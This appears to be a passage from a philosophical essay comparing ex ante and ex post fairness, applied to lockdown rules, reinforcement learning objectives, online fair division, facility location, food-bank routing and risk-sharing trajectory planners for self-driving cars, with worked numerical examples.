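The opposite difficulty arises for the young person who wants to go to the pub. Her one visit adds almost nothing to anyone's risk, and staying at home for months is a real loss to her. John and Curran answer that we should assess the general rule, as we do with flying and climate change, where each person's contribution is tiny but the combined effect is not. As with traffic, the risk to any one older person builds up over many people's visits, so a rule allowing these visits may be wrong even though no single visit would give that older person much of a complaint.

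## Writing the rule into an artificial agent

Officials can argue about each lockdown exemption as it comes up, but an artificial agent, meaning software that chooses its own actions, usually needs a formula written in advance for scoring those actions. Whoever writes the formula must decide whether the agent averages over possible outcomes before or after it compares people.

### Two formulas

Let *u*ᵢ measure how well things turn out for person *i*, let E stand for the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, and let minᵢ pick the lowest figure for any person. An agent's *policy* is the rule that tells it what to do in each situation. The two views then suggest these objectives:

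- **Ex ante:** choose the policy with the highest minᵢ E[*u*ᵢ], the lowest expected utility of any person.
- **Ex post:** choose the policy with the highest E[minᵢ *u*ᵢ], the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off.

Both are maximin rules, and they are convenient stand-ins for rules about the strongest claim because neither lets small gains to many better-off people outweigh a loss to the worst off. But maximin depends only on how badly off people are, while the strength of a person's claim also depends on how much she stands to gain or lose.

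The difference can reverse which person a lottery favours. Suppose a prize would raise Ann's utility from 0 to 1 and Bob's from 0 to 4, and the agent can set any odds. The ex ante formula equalises their expected utilities, so Ann gets an 80 percent chance and Bob gets 20 percent (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). A strongest-claim rule equalises the expected utility each loses by entering the lottery instead of getting the prize for certain, so Ann gets a 20 percent chance and Bob gets 80 percent (Ann loses 0.8 × 1 and Bob loses 0.2 × 4).

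Maximin also fails when nobody can help the worst-off person. If one patient in a million will die whatever the agent does, the lowest utility is 0 under every policy, so the formula ranks saving everyone else equal to saving nobody. A strongest-claim rule ignores that patient, because no option is better for her. Breaking ties by the next-worst position, as Fleurbaey's strictest version does, fixes this problem for maximin.

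### Why the ex ante formula may call for a lottery

Now suppose the prize is worth 1 to both Ann and Bob, and the agent could instead give each of them something worth 0.4.

| Option | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize to Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prize to Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss for the prize | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
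| 0.4 each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The ex ante formula favours the coin toss. The ex post formula favours 0.4 each, because the toss always leaves somebody with nothing.

If the agent can't offer 0.4 each, the ex ante formula still ranks the toss above giving the prize to either person, as Diamond did, while the ex post formula scores all three options equally. In general, the ex post score of a lottery is the average of the scores of the options it mixes, so a lottery can never score higher than the best of them. The ex ante score can rise when an agent mixes options that are bad for different people. An agent that takes the action with the highest score can therefore miss the best ex ante policy, which may require it to act at random.

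### Averages and single runs

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A multi-objective agent receives several rewards at once, such as one for each person it affects, and its *return* is the total of each reward over a whole run. Researchers combine these totals into a single score with a welfare function, such as the minimum.

*Scalarised expected returns* is the ex ante formula, which applies the welfare function to the expected returns. *Expected scalarised returns* is the ex post formula, which applies the welfare function to the totals from each run and then averages the results. The two formulas give the same result if the welfare function is a weighted sum, as in utilitarianism.

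*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates the difference by comparing a lottery that gives two objectives rewards of either (3, 0) or (0, 3) with an option that always gives (1, 1). The lottery averages (1.5, 1.5), but one objective gets nothing in every run. The survey recommends the ex ante form when the same user will run the policy many times, so that her returns add up. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes many videos every day and cares about average speed and power consumption. The ex post form better suits a patient who will have a treatment only once, because she should care about the utility of her own result.

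The results of a policy average out for a person only if the policy affects her many times. If a million patients each have a treatment once, the hospital sees the average result, but each patient gets only one outcome. So even if an agent uses a policy millions of times, it doesn't follow that the policy should take the ex ante form.

An agent with the ex post objective may also have to remember the past. Suppose a storm destroys either Ann's crop or Bob's, each with a 50 percent chance, and a crop is worth 1. The next day the agent can give one of them a replacement, also worth 1.

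- If it remembers who lost the crop and helps that person, both end up with 1.
- If it forgets and tosses a coin, half the time one of them has 2 and the other has 0.

Each person's expected utility is 1 under both the policy with memory and the coin toss, so the ex ante formula gives the two policies the same score. The ex post formula gives the policy with memory a score of 1 and the coin toss 0.5.

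Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, add such a memory to an agent with an *ex ante* objective. They leave the trained agent unchanged and attach a second component that adjusts the agent's action probabilities according to what each party has received so far. In their experiments, this made results much fairer and preserved performance on the main task. They argue that the fairest action generally depends on past rewards. That is right for agents that can't randomise, but it seems too strong for those that can. By randomising, an agent without memory could take each action in each situation as often, on average, at each step as the agent with memory does, so everyone's expected total would be the same.

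*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows that policies that randomise can be fairer than any that don't, which fits the coin toss. Siddique and colleagues also claim that only the welfare of expected returns can properly guarantee fair treatment, because welfare functions are not linear. Non-linearity explains why the two forms give different answers, but it does not show which answer is fair. Ann and Bob could reasonably disagree with the claim once the coin has landed.

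The longer an agent runs, the harder it becomes to keep a full record of what people have received. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes gradually discounting what they received in the past, which keeps the record to a fixed size. But the agent then eventually treats someone who went without long ago like someone who never did.

Harms can also build up over more than one period. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers who share three tasks, with one task much more toxic than the others. If the most skilled worker always does the toxic task, she absorbs about 17.5 units a day. This is below 25, the level around which the daily harm curve rises steeply. But over a 30-day month she absorbs 525 units, well above 400, the corresponding level for monthly harm. If the next most skilled worker relieves her, he absorbs about 28 units in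 a day, which is above the daily level. A responsible employer has to watch both limits, and Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods optimise for only one timescale at a time.

### What an agent can guarantee

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that ex ante fairness is often much easier to achieve than ex post fairness when an agent must decide before it knows everything.

Dütting, Feldman and Molina (*Fair Prophets*, 2026) study an agent that divides a fixed budget among *n* people. It learns how much each person would benefit only when that person arrives, and it can't take back what it has given. They compare this agent with a "prophet" who knows everyone's benefits from the start, and vary a parameter, α, that sets how strongly the welfare function favours the worse off. The function is utilitarian when α is 0, is the geometric mean of people's utilities when α is 1, and approaches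 maximin as α grows without limit.

On the ex ante objective, an agent that knows the probabilities can always achieve at least half of what the prophet achieves, whatever α is. On the ex post objective, if α is above 1, the best it can guarantee is 1/*n* of what the prophet achieves, which it could get by dividing the budget equally without looking at anyone's needs. With 100 people, the guarantees are 50 percent and 1 percent. The ex ante agent does better because it can make up in one run for a person's shortfall in another, while the ex post agent has to keep every run balanced.

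These are worst cases, and an agent may do much better on ordinary problems. The ex ante guarantee also requires the agent to know the probabilities. If the agent has only samples from past data and α is above 1, no finite number of samples lets it guarantee more than 1/*n*. Real agents don't know the true probabilities, so the ex ante formula's advantage may be smaller in practice.

A division that is fair ex ante can still leave one person with nothing. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) considers goods that arrive one at a time. Giving each to a random person is exactly fair ex ante, because nobody expects to prefer another person's share to her own. But if two people share ten equally valuable goods this way, there is about a 1 in 500 chance that one of them gets all ten. The paper also proves that if a random method can guarantee fairness in every possible outcome, some method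 without randomness can give the same guarantee, at least if the order of the goods doesn't depend on the agent's earlier choices.

The gap also appears in choosing where to build something. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen 2026) considers mechanisms that pick a site based on the locations people report, where each person's burden is her distance from the site. Suppose two people live 2 kilometres apart. Tossing a coin to choose between their homes gives each an expected distance of 1 kilometre, the same as building halfway between them, but it always leaves one of them 2 kilometres from the site.

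A planner who knew where everyone lived would build in the middle, but people can shift the midpoint by exaggerating how far out they live. Barak and Talgam-Cohen therefore look for mechanisms under which nobody can lower her expected distance from the site by lying. For people along a road, one such mechanism chooses between the two outermost homes by coin toss. It makes the highest expected distance as low as possible, which is the ex ante objective. For the ex post objective, the best such mechanism can produce a distance 1.5 times the ideal. The gap between the two objectives persists in two dimensions, but when locations have very many dimensions, neither objective allows much improvement on letting one person decide.

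Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026), in *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*, study a food bank's truck that learns how much each place needs only when it arrives. They suggest an ex post objective for one-off relief after a disaster and an ex ante one for weekly deliveries. The ex ante objective makes sense if the same people come every week, because a household that gets too little one week can get more another. They also find that the order of the stops matters more than how the truck divides the food among them. Under certain conditions, the truck should first visit the places whose needs vary most relative to their average, because this removes the most uncertainty while it still has food.

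A similar question arises when a language model writes a statement for people who disagree. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing as a series of choices and looks for a fair probability distribution over possible statements. A distribution counts as fair if no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off without making others in the group worse off. A minority might then have a fair chance of getting a statement it likes, but if the model publishes only one statement, that statement may still include none of the minority's views.

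### Cars that share out risk

A self-driving car constantly makes decisions that affect how much risk different people bear. Moving left to give a cyclist more room may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on every path. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk if it has a better alternative. It then scores the rest for comfort, progress and risk. The risk score has four parts:

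- the average risk to all road users;
- the differences between people's risks;
- the greatest possible harm to anyone, regardless of its probability;
- a reduction in the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, such as someone who breaks a traffic rule.

The ethical planner was tested in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Its principles had equal weights, and responsibility was left out because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner's risks to the car were similar to the selfish planner's, but its risks to other people were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

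The planner mixes incompatible views of risk. It calculates the average and the differences from harms discounted by their probability, as an ex ante theorist would, although the average also adds up risks across people. It does not discount the greatest possible harm, which is closer to Scanlon's 1998 rule than to the ex post formula.

Suppose one path has a 1 percent chance of causing a cyclist 0.9 of the maximum harm, and another has a 50 percent chance of causing the car's passenger 0.3 of it. The discounted risks are 0.009 and 0.15. With equal weights, the three remaining parts add up to about 0.91 for the first path and 0.53 for the second, so the planner chooses the second. It would do the same if the cyclist's chance of injury were one in a million. Geisslinger and colleagues allow for low probabilities by raising the greatest harm to a power, but this shrinks a harm of a given size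 by the same amount however likely it is.

Penalising differences between people's risks causes another problem. Suppose the passenger's risk is 0.02 and the cyclist's is 0.10. The average is 0.06 and the difference is 0.08, for a total of 0.14. If the car took a path that raised the passenger's risk to 0.10 without helping the cyclist, the average would be 0.10 and the difference 0, for a total of 0.10. With equal weights and the same greatest possible harm, the planner chooses this second path, although it is worse for the passenger and better for nobody. No version of the ex ante or ex post view justifies that choice, since nobody has a claim in its favour.

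Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same three parts, without responsibility, to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning. It learned from 1,300 scenarios in a set of recorded traffic data and had to keep its expected total risk cost below a limit. They then tested it on 75 scenarios it had not seen. With the strictest limit, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Average risk to others | Average risk to the car |
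|---|---|---|
| Trained on all road users' risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Trained on the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Standard, no risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |

The agent that considered everybody was also the safest for its own passengers, so sharing out risk need not mean sacrificing them. Its advantage over the standard agent is large, but its advantage over the selfish agent is less certain because results varied widely between scenarios. The limit on risk also works ex ante, since it applies to the average over many drives. Many safe drives can therefore offset one very dangerous drive, although different people are at risk each time.

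Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that earlier planners estimated risk only from the car's perspective. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, but the other driver does not know this. Their planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's movements and includes that uncertainty in the road user's risk. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising everyone's risk together raised the car's risk by 7.45 to 8.71 percent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent, compared with minimising only the car's risk. A planner that considered only other people's risks did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car.

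This planner discounts harms by their probability and then adds up the risks, which makes it close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Small safety gains for enough drivers could therefore outweigh serious danger to one cyclist. Frick's probabilities depend on what the chooser knows, whereas this planner counts the other driver's uncertainty. That is useful because it makes the car more predictable, but it can overstate the chance that she will actually be hurt.

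All three planners estimate each person's risk separately. That is enough for the ex ante formula, but the ex post formula also depends on how the risks are connected, because it treats shared and separate risks differently. A car following the ex post view would have to predict whole accidents, including who would be hurt together.

### Agents that imagine a bargain

An agent could also ask what the people it affects would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI systems. Real negotiations take a lot of time and resources, so the agent would choose among less demanding substitutes, such as simulating the negotiation, asking what would happen if everyone followed a rule, or applying an existing rule. It would put in more effort when the stakes were high or the case was unusual.

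The researchers tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In half the cases the ordinary rule gave the right answer, and in the other half breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the second half. Models that simulated a bargain were almost always right but used the most computation. Models that first chose between these methods fell in between. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, on contractualist assumptions, so the experiment shows that models can follow the method, not that the method is right.

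Their contractualism differs from Scanlon's. It aims for agreements that leave each person better off "in expectation" than without them, which is an ex ante test. But their formula multiplies people's gains together and then takes the expectation of the product, which is the ex post order. In the coin toss for a prize, the loser gains 0, so the expected product is 0. Giving each person 0.4 scores 0.16, so the formula favors that option, even though Ann and Bob, bargaining beforehand, would both prefer the toss.

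Frequent zeros have a strange effect in Mass Vaccination if we measure gains against having no vaccine. Vaccine 1 gives every child 8, so the product is 8 to the power of 1,000,000. Under Vaccine 2, the product is 0 if even one child dies and 10 to the power of 1,000,000 if all survive. Because the risks are independent, the expected product is 9.99 to the power of 1,000,000. The formula therefore favours Vaccine 2, entirely because of the possibility that every child survives, which is almost certain not to happen. Under the lost-list vaccine, 1,000 children are certain to die, so the product is always 0 and the formula favours Vaccine 1.

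Many people want these two verdicts, but the reason for them is absurd. Replacing the product with the geometric mean, which ranks known outcomes in the same way, gives Vaccine 2 a score of almost 0 and Vaccine 1 a score of 8. An agent's designers can therefore change its attitude to risk through a change of scale that looks harmless.

### Which view could an agent hold?

The answer here is an inference from the earlier cases, not a published result. It starts from three facts: an artificial agent always acts on probabilities, it may apply one policy to millions of people, and it can often find out who is at risk.

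The agent always acts on probabilities that it has to keep updating, and many planners recalculate after every step. This is a problem for the ex ante formula, because an agent that recalculated from scratch after each coin toss would keep tossing. It can avoid this by counting the chance that the loser has already had, or by carrying out its original plan.

An example from online discussions of decision theory shows what sticking to a plan involves. Alice wants to move to Atlanta, and her husband Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob applies for a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city, and has an 80 percent chance of getting it. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob is already likely to do very well.

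For example, suppose Alice gets a utility of 2 from Atlanta and 1 from either Boston or California, while Bob gets 1 from Atlanta, 3 from Boston and 10 from California. Suppose also that they multiply their expected utilities together and don't consider lotteries between Atlanta and Boston.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
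| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The couple violates the *independence* axiom of standard decision theory, which says that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not change which is better. Critics argue that someone could exploit them, because if Bob doesn't get the job, they should be willing to pay to switch from Atlanta to Boston, and so they lose money by having made the plan. Defenders reply that the couple won't switch, because they still care about what was fair before they knew the outcome.

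That is a consistent policy, and it may be easier for a machine to follow than for a disappointed husband. But sticking to a plan looks worse when lives are at stake. An ex ante agent that had chosen a vaccine while the list was lost, and then recovered the list, would still use that vaccine, knowing which 1,000 children would die. If it recalculated instead, it would save them, but it would have had the same reason as the ministry not to recover the list. The ex post formula avoids both problems. It scores each whole outcome and averages the scores, so free information can never lower the expected score, as long as the agent remembers what people have already received.

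Repeated risks are harder for the ex post formula to handle. Suppose a car can save its passenger five seconds by leaving a pedestrian less room, which adds a one in a billion risk of killing him. On the 10-point scale, the pedestrian's claim is 0.00000001 and the passenger's is about 0.00000002, if we value five seconds as a share of an eighty-year life. On either view, the car may do this once.

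If a fleet does this ten billion times, the expected number of deaths is ten, so someone will almost certainly die. An ex post theorist who judges the whole policy must now count a claim of almost 10 against it, while a passenger who saved five seconds 50,000 times would have a claim of only 0.001. The theorist can't reply that each journey is a separate decision, as she might for human drivers, because the company makes one choice when it installs the software. Levine and colleagues include a test that suits this case, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. But if the ex post view were applied strictly to software, it would keep requiring slower cars, just as it would keep requiring lower speed limits.

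Ignoring tiny risks would avoid this result, but for a bad reason. An agent that rounded any risk below one in a million down to zero could cause almost 1,000 deaths over a billion journeys while treating every journey as safe. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, note that people sometimes neglect small probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them. They also argue that adding up everyone's expected harm can mislead, because it treats one certain victim like a 1/*n* risk to each of *n* people. Weighting the probabilities can separate these cases, but an agent that neglects small risks will prefer to spread the risk over many people, while one that exaggerates them may prefer to harm one known person.

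The ex ante formula handles the fleet better, provided that the agent adds up each person's risks over the whole policy. Someone who crosses in front of these cars 50,000 times has a claim of 0.0005, which is less than the frequent passenger's 0.001. Someone who crosses 500,000 times has a claim of 0.005, so the policy should change. But the company chooses the software before it knows who will be a pedestrian and who will be a passenger. If everyone had the same odds of ending up in each position, the ex ante view would agree with utilitarianism, as it does about the hostages. It gives distinctive protection only to people whose position is predictable, such as those who live beside a busy junction and never travel by car.

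Finding out who is at risk could restore some of that protection, because a car can often see that the person ahead is a child or uses a wheelchair. Whether the agent should use that information is a separate question. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and gender out of their estimates of harm, in line with ethics committees' recommendations, even though an older pedestrian may be more likely to die in the same collision.

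The ex post formula is therefore easier for an agent to hold coherently. A fleet's designers would have to soften it to let the fleet drive at normal speeds, for example by setting α below 1 in Dütting and colleagues' welfare function. Large gains to others can then make up for someone ending with nothing, which is impossible when α is 1 or more. With α below 1, an agent that knows the probabilities can also guarantee at least 19 percent of the prophet's result, however many people there are. But enough saved seconds could then outweigh a pedestrian's life, which non-aggregative theories are meant to rule out.
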